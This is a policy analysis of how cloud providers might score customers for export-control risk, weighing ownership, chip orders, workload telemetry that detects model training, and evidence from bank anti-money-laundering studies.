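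Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, describes the two companies as a workaround for export controls. This is a claim about their purpose, which is much harder to establish from corporate records than their ownership. The sales may well have been legal, because delivering chips to an American company in California is not an export, whoever owns the company. The affiliates rule wouldn't have changed this even if it had been in force, because it applies to foreign companies. A later shipment or lease to Southeast Asia is a separate transaction, and its legality would depend on the chips, the recipient and the date.

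These owners seem to have been easier to find than Megaspeed's, since reporters found them in records. Nvidia could have searched those records too, or asked for the owners' names as a condition of partnership. Following the second company's registration history would have revealed its parent, which a search for the company's new name on the Entity List would have missed.

A score would have been based on the Chinese parent, which falls in the highest ownership grade. If either company rented more than 1,000 controlled chips for a purpose that matched its workload, it would score 72 despite its Californian address. The executive's degree is weaker evidence. Egan and Heim's suggested profile includes current affiliations with research institutions, which seems sensible because a person may have graduated decades ago and done nothing for the military since.

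### Shenzhen University

Reuters reported in August 2024 that a procurement document showed Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on its Amazon Web Services account to rent Nvidia chips for an unspecified project. The university bought the access through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Amazon said it complied with US law, which did not restrict such rentals at the time.

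At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, the money would buy 5,600 chip-hours, enough to run one eight-chip server for about a month. That is far below every compute threshold anyone has proposed.

The procurement document was public, but a provider would have had to search for it in Chinese and connect it to an account in the intermediary's name. Amazon could see the account and its usage, but it is unclear whether it knew the university was the end user. This kind of search works best on public bodies that have to publish their purchases, a requirement that does not apply to private AI developers.

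If the provider knew that the university was the end user, the university would score 70 on the invented sheet: 30 points for state control, 5 for its small amount of compute, 15 for an unclear purpose, 10 for its location and 10 for the chips. It would get enhanced checks. If it explained the project and its workload fit the explanation, its score would drop to 60 and stay below the cut-off. If the provider knew only about the intermediary, the total might be the same, but the provider would investigate Yunda instead of the university.

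### Informative, but easy to obscure

Supporters of using ownership as a signal can point out that ownership mattered in all four cases. Who controls a company affects who can obtain its models, even if the company opens an office in Singapore or changes its name. Owners have reason to avoid transferring real control, because they would have to give up power over the business. For a government worried about a rival state, ownership is more directly related to the harm than any other signal.

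The four cases are a biased sample, though. Reporters and investigators looked into these customers partly because of their Chinese connections, so ownership was likely to seem important. Nobody has published a comparable count of customers with similar connections who proved harmless. The cases show that ownership can be relevant, but not how often it identifies the right customer.

Critics reply that ownership is also the easiest signal to obscure. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents, but the customer can hide its owner by using a nominee, a loan agreement or a holding company in a country with a closed register. In the Megaspeed case, investigators in two countries spent many months investigating a company whose registered parent was on public record.

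Both views are plausible, since actual control is very informative but the record of it is easy to falsify. Finding a worrying owner is therefore stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose records show a D:5 owner for 40 percent of customers of concern and 4 percent of harmless ones. Finding such an owner would multiply the odds that a customer is of concern by ten. Finding none would reduce those odds by only about 38 percent, because 60 percent of the customers of concern would also have clean records. A provider should add points to a customer's score for a worrying owner but subtract few for a reassuring one.

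Supporters of scoring also reply that hiding an owner can itself be a signal of risk. Banking standards already treat needlessly complicated ownership as a sign of higher risk, and the suspended affiliates rule treated an unknown ownership percentage as a problem for the exporter to resolve.

This works when the provider can see that something is missing. If the imaging firm refused to identify its lender, or named a controller who never appeared at meetings and couldn't describe the project, the provider would have good reason to ask more. It works much less well against a convincing deception. A nominee with a plausible background and complete paperwork looks like an ordinary owner, and a simple false ownership structure may attract less attention than an honest but complicated one.

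Complex ownership is also common among harmless companies. Startups take money from funds with dozens of investors, and families hold shares through trusts for reasons unrelated to export controls. A provider that gave the highest ownership grade to every customer whose structure it found hard to follow would mostly penalize customers for ordinary ownership arrangements.

A narrower version of the signal seems more useful. The provider can ask each large customer to name the people who control it, then compare the answer with who negotiates the contract, who pays and who has authority over the account. A contradiction is stronger evidence than a complex ownership structure alone, and the customer has a chance to explain it. The provider has to know which customers to ask, though, and a front company will pass if its answer matches what the provider sees.

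## Whether chip type and workload patterns reveal what a customer is doing

A front company can hide its real owners behind a nominee, but it still has to run its jobs on the provider's machines. The provider knows which chips it rented out and can record how heavily the customer uses them. Working out the customer's purpose from this information is harder, because the same chips can train a language model, run a chatbot or search for new drugs.

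### What the hardware order shows

Chip type is the easiest of the five signals to establish, since the provider's invoice lists the model and number of chips. Outsiders can check it too. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the US to confirm the chips' capabilities, though laboratory tests can't confirm how the buyer will use them.

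A hardware order is most useful for ruling things out. Suppose a customer rents eight H100s for a week, and each performs 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent utilization:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

That is about one fifty-thousandth of 10^26, so the customer can't be training a frontier model on those chips. Heim and colleagues describe a customer's total compute as an upper bound on the compute used by any single job. A customer with 1,000 chips could use its total compute for one training run, several smaller ones, or serving a finished model.

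The network connecting the chips gives some further evidence of what a customer is doing, since training a large model requires a fast one. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a customer who ordered tens of thousands of chips on such a network was much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. That seems right, but a check on compute volume would already have flagged anyone ordering that many chips.

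For a customer with 500 or 1,000 chips, a fast network is weaker evidence of large language model training. Weather simulations need one, as does running a finished model that is too big for a single server. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 linked chips, so a customer may have a fast network simply because it came with the chips. A slow network is better evidence that a customer is not training such a model, because training would be difficult on chips that barely communicate. A drug company could still use those chips to test millions of molecules separately.

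Chip type should probably keep its low weight in the invented score sheet, because nearly every harmless AI startup would get the highest grade for it.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues defined five levels of data that could help a provider check its customers. They based the levels on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

| Level | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer change it? |
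|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Billing records | Chip type, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Cluster records | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Yes | Only by altering the job, probably making it slower |
| Server records | How busy each chip's processors and memory are | Some providers do, and others could | Only by altering the job, probably making it slower |
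| The job itself | Code, data, hyperparameters | No, by design | The provider can't normally check |

A customer's code, data and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for a training run, such as the size of the model) would show most directly what the customer is doing. Providers normally design their services so that they can't inspect any of these, partly because customers store trade secrets and medical records in the cloud.

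Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, but they reveal little about the customer's purpose. Cluster and server records are the most promising compromise between being hard to falsify and revealing purpose. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such records to understand customers' jobs and improve their services. A rule that relied on these records might therefore need little new equipment, though six interviews are too few to establish how common the practice is.

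Providers also need to trust the readings. A customer that rents part of a machine usually can't alter what the provider's own software records, but one that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may control the software that reads the chips, and could make it report false numbers. The provider can compare those numbers with readings from its own power meters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the chip nor the machine around it is trustworthy. These measurements can indicate that a chip is busy, but they don't yet show what it is busy with.

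### Why training leaves a different trace

Training a model means repeating three stages. In the forward pass, the model processes some data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each of the model's parameters contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, the chips adjust the parameters. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, estimate that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as inference. They consider this a physical limit that no customer can get around. But a provider can't see how many tokens a customer has processed, so it can't calculate the energy per token and has to look at how the chips' activity varies over time instead.

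One difference comes from memory. To write the next token for one user, a chip has to read the entire model from its memory but does very little arithmetic with it. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 billion bytes. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

Reading the model: 16 × 10^9 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 milliseconds

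Doing the arithmetic: 16 × 10^9 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 0.016 milliseconds

During inference, the processors could do the arithmetic about 300 times faster than the memory can supply the numbers, so they are idle most of the time and draw less power. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model from memory, which keeps the processors busy. A popular chatbot can narrow the gap in power use by answering many users at once, but Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference still used less power than training.

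Training also follows a pattern. The chips repeat the same step thousands of times, exchange updates at regular intervals and occasionally save a copy of the model. This can continue day and night for weeks. A chatbot may also run for months, but its activity rises when its users wake up and falls when they go to bed.

Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to involve little internet traffic, but traffic volume may not distinguish training from running a chatbot. A chatbot that writes a million tokens per second sends out only about 4 million bytes of text per second. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 60 trillion bytes, so loading it evenly over 90 days would take about 8 million bytes per second. The pattern of traffic is more useful, since a chatbot receives a constant stream of small requests from outside, while a developer can load training data in a few large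 batches.

### Experiments on classifying jobs

An early test used data from an MIT cluster that included 224 servers with two Nvidia V100 chips each, according to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022). The organizers hoped to save energy and improve scheduling, but also to identify policy violations. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), researchers ran and labeled 3,430 jobs using ten kinds of neural network for images, language and graphs. The jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings of chip activity.

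Heim and colleagues report that classifiers told the ten kinds apart with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that real customers use a greater variety of software and hardware than researchers running their own jobs. The task also differed from a provider's, because a provider would want to know whether a language model is being trained or answering questions, and distinguishing it from an image model doesn't show that.

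In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's readings can show that it is training a model. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips report as standard, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and recorded them once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used 30-second stretches of these readings and was 98.2 percent accurate. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else.

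The classifier also worked well on jobs and chips that were not in its training data. An early version averaged 97.6 percent accuracy on ordinary jobs that the researchers had left out, and accuracy was above 99 percent on types of chip not used in training. This matters because a provider can't collect examples of everything its customers might run.

However, the experiments were very small compared with frontier training, using about 117 chip-hours in total and no more than eight chips at once. The 48,000-chip run that Heim and Egan used as an example would use that many chip-hours in about nine seconds. Larger runs may well be easier to recognize, since traffic between chips provides more evidence, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips. But this is an extrapolation from eight chips to tens of thousands.

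The error rate also applies to single 30-second recordings, but a provider has to judge a customer. A customer who runs only a chatbot on one chip would produce 2,880 recordings in a day, and at an error rate of 3.06 percent, about 88 of them would look like training. The provider could ignore isolated alarms and act only on a pattern that lasts for hours, which works if the errors are scattered at random. But if the errors come from one unusual type of job, the customer who runs it will look suspicious every day.

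Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a physical probe instead of the chip's own readings. They clamped it around the power cables of one H200 and measured the current ten million times a second for five seconds. Their 930 recordings covered 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

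The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Memory limits the chip's speed during the update, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. A step in a large training run can last longer than five seconds, so a provider would probably need longer recordings. It would also have to attach a probe to each chip it wanted to monitor, which is practical for occasional checks but expensive across a whole data center.

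None of these three tests used jobs from paying cloud customers. The Azure power measurements came from a commercial cloud, but Microsoft's researchers were studying energy use, not trying to identify what customers were doing. The two 2026 teams disguised some of their own training jobs. Their detectors caught nearly all the jobs with disguises they had been trained on, but could miss half or more of the jobs with an unfamiliar disguise.

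The results make it likely that a provider can recognize ordinary training by a customer who isn't hiding it. Providers could test how well this works in practice by asking volunteer customers to label their jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their labeled records, which would make the test more varied.

### Work that is hard to classify

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program grades them, and the developer updates the model to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference and can take up most of the computing time. If the developer uses separate chips for writing answers and updating the model, many of its chips will look as though they are serving a chatbot.

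Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build models that reason through problems, but neither 2026 team lists it among its test jobs. Network records might help distinguish this training from a chatbot serving users, since the chatbot receives requests from outside, unlike a model practicing on math problems. Someone would have to test network records together with workload patterns before a provider relied on the combination.

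*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable as developers do more fine-tuning and spend more compute on running models. Mistaking one for the other would not by itself change whether a data center needs a license under the remote access rule, which is meant to cover both. The mistake matters more for a risk score. The Singapore chatbot company, for example, might have avoided the points it got for appearing to train a model if it had been using reinforcement learning.

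Workload patterns are harder to interpret when many teams share a cluster. Suppose a research institute rents 600 chips for forty teams, some of which train models while others simulate proteins. The cluster's total power draw won't match any one kind of work. Records from individual chips would be more informative, but the provider may not know which chips are working on the same job, because the institute's own software assigns them. Forty small training jobs could then look much like one large job.

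If the customer is a reseller, or a tenant like Speedmatrix that serves its own clients, the provider may classify every job correctly and still not know whose job it is.

### The recommender exception

Data centers need to make a finer distinction under the remote access rule, which exempts "qualifying" commercial recommender systems, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Suppose a video company with a parent in Beijing rents 5,000 B200s in Norway and claims it uses them only to choose which videos people see. The chips total 180 million TPP, 15 times the threshold. The data center needs no license if the claim is true, but probably needs one if the company also trains a language model there.

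The company could easily want to do both. ByteDance, for example, owns TikTok and also develops language models, so knowing that it is the customer wouldn't show what it is doing.

Detecting training is almost no help to the provider, because lawful customers also train models. A video company has to keep retraining its recommender as new videos appear and tastes change, so its cluster would show both training and inference. The provider needs to know what kind of model the company is training, and neither 2026 team included recommenders in its tests.

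Older recommender systems might be recognizable from their workload patterns because they store huge tables of numbers describing users and products, and spend much of their time looking up entries scattered across memory. But several companies now build recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and these probably produce patterns more like those of language models.

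The closest evidence comes from WAVE, a system that Rahman and Tajdari compare with their own. It distinguishes families of inference jobs with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using much more detailed measurements. These measurements add 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. A provider might take them during a brief inspection, but customers would not accept such a slowdown all day.

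Some systems would be hard to classify even with perfect measurements. An online shop might use one model to rank its products, write their descriptions and answer shoppers' questions. Whether that model still counts as a recommender is a legal question that can't be settled by measuring power use.

### Four kinds of evidence

A contract is the simplest way to limit what the video company does, though it records only what the company promised to do. The contract could restrict the chips to recommendations and let the provider inspect the work and end the service after a breach. It is worth having because the company couldn't later claim to have misunderstood the limits. The company also gives up little privacy, since it reveals only its general purpose until the provider inspects its work.

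The contract could also limit the hardware. If the provider split the 5,000 chips into small groups with only slow connections between them, the company would have a much harder time training a large language model. The provider could enforce this limit without looking at the company's work. But a large modern recommender may also need fast connections between the groups.

A customer attestation is a signed statement about what the customer is running. Its value depends on how specific it is. If the video company writes that it "operates recommender systems," the provider could use almost no reading from the company's chips to disprove it. If the company writes that it retrains a ranking model of a certain size on 800 chips every night between two and five, the provider can check whether 800 chips become busy at two. Heim and colleagues propose collecting such statements, comparing them with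 the results of automated classification, and following up when the results are unclear.

More specific statements reduce the company's privacy more, because they reveal how large its models are and how often it updates them, which a competitor would like to know. The provider may also be a competitor. For example, Google and Amazon both rent out chips, and Google also owns YouTube while Amazon also recommends products.

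Telemetry, meaning automatic readings from the chips and the network, can test such a statement. The provider could also ask whether the company's recommendations plausibly need so much compute. Suppose the app has 100 million daily users who each refresh their feed 50 times, and the system scores 1,000 videos at each refresh, using 10^10 operations per video:

10^8 × 50 × 1,000 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^22 operations a day

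If each B200 performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent utilization, the cluster performs:

5,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day

Ranking videos would account for only about a seventh of the work. The company might be using the rest to retrain its recommender or to train a language model. The calculation can't distinguish between these, and the company could explain away the gap by exaggerating how much computing each video takes. The provider can still use the calculation to ask the company specifically about the gap.

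Rahman and Tajdari argue that their readings, nine numbers recorded once a second, preserve privacy because they don't include the model, its training data or its settings. The readings do leave these out, but a provider could still use them to infer when a company is preparing a new model, how much it is spending on the effort and whether its app is losing users. A provider that kept the readings for years would have a detailed history of each customer's business.

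More detailed measurements can reveal a customer's model and its users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical traces to recover the design and parameters of neural networks. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from the routing inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network. Recording more detail to catch more training could therefore put the customer's users at risk.

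A provider may not need that much detail. The accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier changed little when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 measurements a second. They didn't measure how much private information an attacker could still extract at that rate, so a provider should be careful about storing even the reduced recordings. A provider would be sensible to keep only the classifier's result and discard everything else immediately.

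An audit would provide the strongest evidence. An auditor with access to the code, the job logs and a sample of the saved models could see whether a model takes in viewing histories and scores videos, or takes in text and generates more text. The auditor could also find out what the other six-sevenths of the compute was used for.

The audit is also by far the most intrusive on privacy. A video company's recommender is one of its most valuable secrets, and the system's logs may show what millions of people watch. The company might also need Beijing's permission to show the code to a foreign auditor, because China has restricted exports of personalized recommendation technology since 2020. An independent auditor who reported only whether the work qualified for the exception would reduce the exposure, but the company would still have to trust the auditor.

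An audit also goes out of date, since the company could pass in March and start training a language model in April. Telemetry can help, because a sudden change in the cluster's daily pattern would give the provider a reason to send the auditor back. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

Confidential computing may eventually make audits less intrusive. It runs a job inside a protected part of the chip, which can produce a signed record of the program without revealing the program or its data. An auditor could approve one version of the recommender, and the provider could then check that the cluster was still running it. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this kind of proof still needed technical development. Someone would still have to read the code once, and the auditor would have to approve each new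 version, which could be a heavy burden for a company that changes its recommender weekly.

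## How much better the extra signals target the checks

Tracing owners and studying workloads costs a provider money and takes away some of its customers' privacy. Supporters of scoring think this is worthwhile because the extra signals would direct checks to the right customers more often than a chip count would. How much more often depends on how strongly each signal is associated with customers of concern and how much the signals overlap.

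### Combining signals

A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of customers of concern who show it, divided by the share of harmless customers who show it. Suppose 80 percent of customers of concern rent a large volume of compute, and only 4 percent of harmless customers do. The ratio for high volume is then 20. Finding a signal multiplies the odds that a customer is of concern by that signal's ratio:

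odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

All the figures in this example are invented. At a base rate of 0.2 percent, a provider has 2 customers of concern for every 998 harmless ones, so the odds start at about 0.002. If the signals are independent, the provider can multiply those odds by each signal's likelihood ratio. Having a parent in a D:5 country has a ratio of 10, and having offices or log-ins there has a ratio of 5.

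High volume: 0.002 × 20 = 0.04, or a chance of about 4 percent

D:5 parent as well: 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, or about 29 percent

D:5 location as well: 0.4 × 5 = 2, or about 67 percent

The third step is probably wrong. Most companies with a Chinese parent also have an office or some staff in China, whether or not they are of concern. Once the provider knows about the parent, the log-ins add almost no information, so multiplying by 5 counts the same fact twice. The correct ratio for location compares only customers who already show the other two signals. If 95 percent of those of concern and 90 percent of the harmless ones have a D:5 location, the ratio is about 1.06.

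The table follows 100,000 invented customers through the same steps.

| Signals found | Of concern | Harmless | Chance that a flagged customer is of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% |
| High volume | 160 | 3,992 | 4% |
| High volume and D:5 parent | 64 | 160 | 29% |
| All three, if location is independent | 32 | 16 | 67% |
| All three, if location mostly follows ownership | 61 | 144 | 30% |

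Requiring a D:5 parent cuts the number of enhanced checks from 4,152 to 224, but the provider examines only 64 of the 200 customers of concern, compared with 160 under the volume signal alone. A score can avoid some of this loss by letting other signals make up for a missing parent, but it will then flag more harmless customers.

A score sheet can double count too, because adding points has the same effect as multiplying odds if the points are proportional to the logarithms of the ratios. The invented score sheet adds 24 points if a customer has a D:5 parent and another 8 if the customer is based in a D:5 country. The low weight on location limits the double counting.

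Signals also overlap in real data. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, built a model that sorts a bank's money laundering alerts. When they added the number of other accounts each account dealt with, the model found 11.6 percentage points more of the suspicious accounts at the same rate of false alarms. When they instead added each account's closeness to known suspicious accounts, the gain was 13.4 points. Adding both gained only 15.5 points, compared with the 25 points that the separate gains add up to.

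### Five invented customers

The methods make different mistakes, which are easiest to see when the answers are known in advance. In the next example, compute-only tiers require enhanced checks above 1,000 chips. The fixed conditions, including a threshold of about 758 H100s, come from the remote access rule as Morrison Foerster describes it, but are used here to decide on checks instead of licenses. The scoring method uses the invented sheet and requires a written explanation from 45 points and enhanced checks from 65.

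All five customers rent H100s. Four describe their work accurately, and the state institute leaves its purpose unclear. The provider accepts that the retailer's work qualifies for the recommender exemption.

| Customer | Of concern? | Compute-only tiers | Fixed conditions | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US university, 3,000 chips | No | Enhanced (false alarm) | Basic | 48: explanation |
| Singapore start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, 900 chips | Yes | Basic (miss) | Enhanced | 62: explanation (miss) |
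| Chinese retailer running recommendations, 3,000 chips | No | Enhanced (false alarm) | Basic | 80: enhanced (false alarm) |
| US firm with a hidden owner in Shenzhen, 1,500 chips | Yes | Enhanced | Basic (miss) | 48: explanation (miss) |
| Chinese state institute, 60 chips | Yes | Basic (miss) | Basic (miss) | 70: enhanced |

Compute-only tiers flag the university and the retailer because they are large, and miss the start-up and the institute because they are below the threshold. They are the only method that sends the firm with the hidden owner to enhanced checks. This is partly luck, since the firm would not have been flagged with 900 chips. The checks also might not uncover its owner.

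The fixed conditions produce no false alarms here. They clear the university because it has no D:5 parent, and the retailer because of the exemption. They miss the institute, which rents too little, and the firm whose parent the provider can't see. If the retailer were secretly training a language model, the conditions would probably miss that too.

The score is the only method that flags the institute, because state control and an unclear purpose outweigh its small size. It also flags the retailer, because the sheet has no exemption for recommender systems. An override would fix that. The start-up falls three points short of being flagged because it gets a low grade for a workload that fits its stated purpose.

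The university and the firm with the hidden owner both score 48 because the provider sees the same grades for both, so no choice of weights could separate them. The start-up's result would be easier to correct, since a cut-off of 60 would catch the start-up without changing the other four results. But only someone who already knew which customers were of concern would know to choose 60.

Each method catches one of the three customers of concern, but that reflects the choice of examples. Compute-only tiers would be much more wasteful than this table suggests for a provider with hundreds of university customers and few state institutes. To compare the methods properly, someone would have to run them on a large number of real customers.

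### What happens to banks' alerts

Nobody seems to have published such a test. A search turns up proposals such as Egan and Heim's, which describes a threshold and a list of warning signs but doesn't measure how well they work. Egan and Heim want providers to record whom they supply with above-threshold compute and whom they refuse, and those records could eventually make a test possible. For now, the closest evidence comes from banks.

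Few bank alerts lead to a follow-up by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks by their own trade association, found that the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of these reports, which is very roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts.

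The same survey allows a crude comparison between a threshold and human judgment. Banks must report large cash transactions whether or not anything looks wrong, and law enforcement followed up on an average of 0.44 percent of those reports. It followed up about nine times as often on reports that bank staff filed because they were suspicious. Customer risk ratings did less well. Of the banks' roughly 2.36 million "high risk" customers, about 6 percent were the subject of a suspicious activity report and 0.3 percent of a follow-up.

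These figures probably understate how useful the reports are. Some agencies can search the reports without contacting the bank, and GAO, the US government's audit office, found that agencies without direct access may not know about them. The ABA Banking Journal reports that 16 to 40 percent of FBI investigations in fiscal year 2024, depending on the crime, were linked to a suspicious activity or cash report. A link doesn't mean that the report started the investigation, and with 25 million reports filed that year, some matches would occur anyway.

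Even the government's evaluation is incomplete. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critical article for the Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) says the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network has not released all the data needed to judge the reporting system. Cloud regulators could avoid this problem by requiring feedback on each report from the start.

### Scoring models against simple rules

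Scoring models have reduced false alarms at banks, though most alerts remain false. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, compared a model with the existing rules at DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained it on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016, using about 1,100 facts about the people involved, their recent payments and any earlier alerts, and tested it on the next six months.

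The test set contained 2,410 ordinary transactions chosen at random and 2,557 that had triggered the bank's rules, of which staff had reported 147 to the authorities. Staff who worked down the model's ranking would have found 95 percent of the reported transactions with 36 percent fewer checks than the rules needed for the same share. About 9 percent of those checks would have led to a report, compared with about 6 percent under the rules. To find 80 percent of the reported transactions, staff would have needed 51 percent fewer checks than under the rules, and about 12 percent of the checks would have led to a report.

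*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, still cites the 51 percent saving. Achieving that saving means missing a fifth of the reported transactions. A bank that mostly sees small frauds might accept that, but a cloud provider with ten customers of concern would miss two of them.

The DNB test also measures how closely the model agrees with the bank's staff, since banks rarely learn whether a suspect was guilty. Nobody had investigated the ordinary transactions, so if the model had found laundering that the rules missed, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

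Eddin and colleagues, several of whom work for the software company Feedzai, report a larger improvement. Their data covered about half a million transfers that triggered alerts at an unnamed bank over roughly a year. More than 97 percent of the alerts on accounts were false. The model removed 80 percent of the false alerts and kept over 90 percent of the real ones. Out of 1,000 alerts, 30 of them real, that would leave about 27 real alerts and 194 false ones. The share of alerts that were real would rise from 3 percent to 12 percent, which would help the staff a lot, although about seven of every eight remaining alerts would still be false.

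A model can reach much higher precision if its users accept that it will miss nearly all the real cases. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) used a benchmark set of 1.43 million transactions, 1,697 of which were laundering. A simple rule flagged any transaction that was unusually large or crossed a border, which is a bit like combining compute volume with location.

| Method | Alerts | Laundering found | Precision | Recall |
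|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | About 150,000 | 525 | 0.35% | 31% |
| Scoring model | 72 | 64 | 89% | 4% |

Neither result would suit a cloud provider, because the rule would overwhelm its staff and the model would leave 1,633 cases unexamined. With a lower cut-off, the model would find more cases but also raise more false alarms, so a claim about precision means little without the recall at the same cut-off.

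Some of the other high figures come from synthetic data. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) tested ways to detect people who split up payments to avoid notice. For most of the patterns tested, about 70 percent of the accounts its best methods flagged were laundering money. More than half of the alerts from two older methods were false. Researchers who generate the data know which accounts are laundering money, but they also choose the laundering patterns that the methods have to detect.

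### Scoring whole companies

Cloud providers would judge customers rather than single payments, so studies that score companies are a closer match. *A machine learning approach for the detection of firms* (Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi, 2024) presents a risk score for Italian companies, developed at the Bank of Italy's financial intelligence unit. The data included 28,570 companies with probable links to organized crime, most of them identified by matching suspicious transaction reports with anti-mafia investigations. The score draws on each company's accounts, debts and staffing, and on measures of how opaque its owners and directors are.

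The score flagged 76 percent of the linked companies and cleared 74 percent of the others. About 74 percent of the flagged companies were linked, in a test that used roughly equal numbers of linked and lawful companies. In the full data, only about 1.4 percent of the records belonged to linked companies. At that rate, a flagged company would have about a 4 percent chance of being linked. The true chance may be a little higher, because some of the companies counted as lawful are probably undetected criminal ones.

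Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, tested ownership more directly. For about 3 million companies in nine European countries, they measured how unusually complex the ownership was, how many owners came from blacklisted countries, and whether trusts or similar arrangements hid the owners. They combined these measures with each company's country and industry to predict which companies would appear on sanctions lists or in enforcement records. They also used balanced samples, so the last column of the next table recalculates the chances at the real base rates.

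| What the score looked for | Base rate | Found | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged company is a real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organized crime links, normal cut-off | 1.4% | 76% | 26% | 2.9 | 4% |
| Organized crime links, very high cut-off | 1.4% | 23% | 2% | 10 | 13% |
| Sanctioned companies | 0.004% | 83% | 13% | 6.5 | 0.02% |
| Companies with enforcement records | 0.087% | 68% | 27% | 2.5 | 0.2% |

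At 0.02 percent, about one in 4,000 flagged companies would really be under sanctions. Even the ratio of 6.5 may be too high. Only 117 companies in the data were under sanctions, so the researchers drew repeatedly from them to make a sample ten times as large. Copies of the same company could then have ended up in both the training and test data, which would make the test too easy.

These scores combine many facts about each company, yet at normal cut-offs none reaches the ratio of 10 used for ownership alone in the earlier example. With a ratio of 3, a customer already flagged for high volume would have about an 11 percent chance of being of concern, compared with 29 percent at a ratio of 10. That is still nearly three times the chance based on volume alone.

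The ratio for ownership also depends on which harm is the concern. A confirmed D:5 parent would have a very high ratio if the concern is control from a D:5 country, but perhaps a ratio close to 1 if the concern is dangerous models from anywhere.

Missing information about owners was the least useful of the three ownership measures that Jofre and colleagues tried for predicting crime, while unusual complexity was often helpful. This gives some support for treating needlessly complicated ownership as a warning sign, but less for penalizing every customer whose owners are hard to identify. The published version, *Financial crime risk assessment* (Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi, 2024), covered 2.6 million companies in eight countries and again found that ownership measures helped predict crime.

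The 2021 study also compared a method that assumes signals are independent with one that doesn't. The method that assumes independence found 74 percent of sanctioned companies, while the other found 83 percent with slightly fewer false alarms. For companies with sanctioned owners, they found 87 and 88 percent. Double counting may therefore be a much more serious problem for some targets than for others.

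### What a single extra signal adds

The Bank of Italy study shows more about which signals matter than a comparison between a scoring model and a rule, because Cariello and colleagues retrained their model without its only geographical fact, the average economic output of the company's province. The share of linked companies the model found fell from 76 to 72 percent, and the share of lawful companies it cleared fell from 74 to 72 percent, so location helped only a little when added to the other signals.

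In southern Italy, where organized crime is more common, including location made a flag less informative. The model with location flagged 86 percent of linked companies in the south and 42 percent of lawful ones, a ratio of about 2.1. Without location, it flagged 71 and 31 percent, a ratio of 2.3. Knowing that a company is in the south can't help distinguish it from other companies there. Similarly, giving every Chinese customer extra points wouldn't help a cloud provider tell a military contractor from an online shop.

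New kinds of information can help more. *Improving client risk classification with machine learning* (Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard, 2024) used a bank's data on small and medium-sized businesses to predict which ones would later make suspicious transactions. Adding company accounts and credit scores greatly improved the predictions. Workload patterns might help a cloud provider in the same way, because they come from a different source than ownership and location. But even a classifier that recognizes training perfectly could add little if most harmless customers with large amounts of compute are also training models.

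### How far the results carry over

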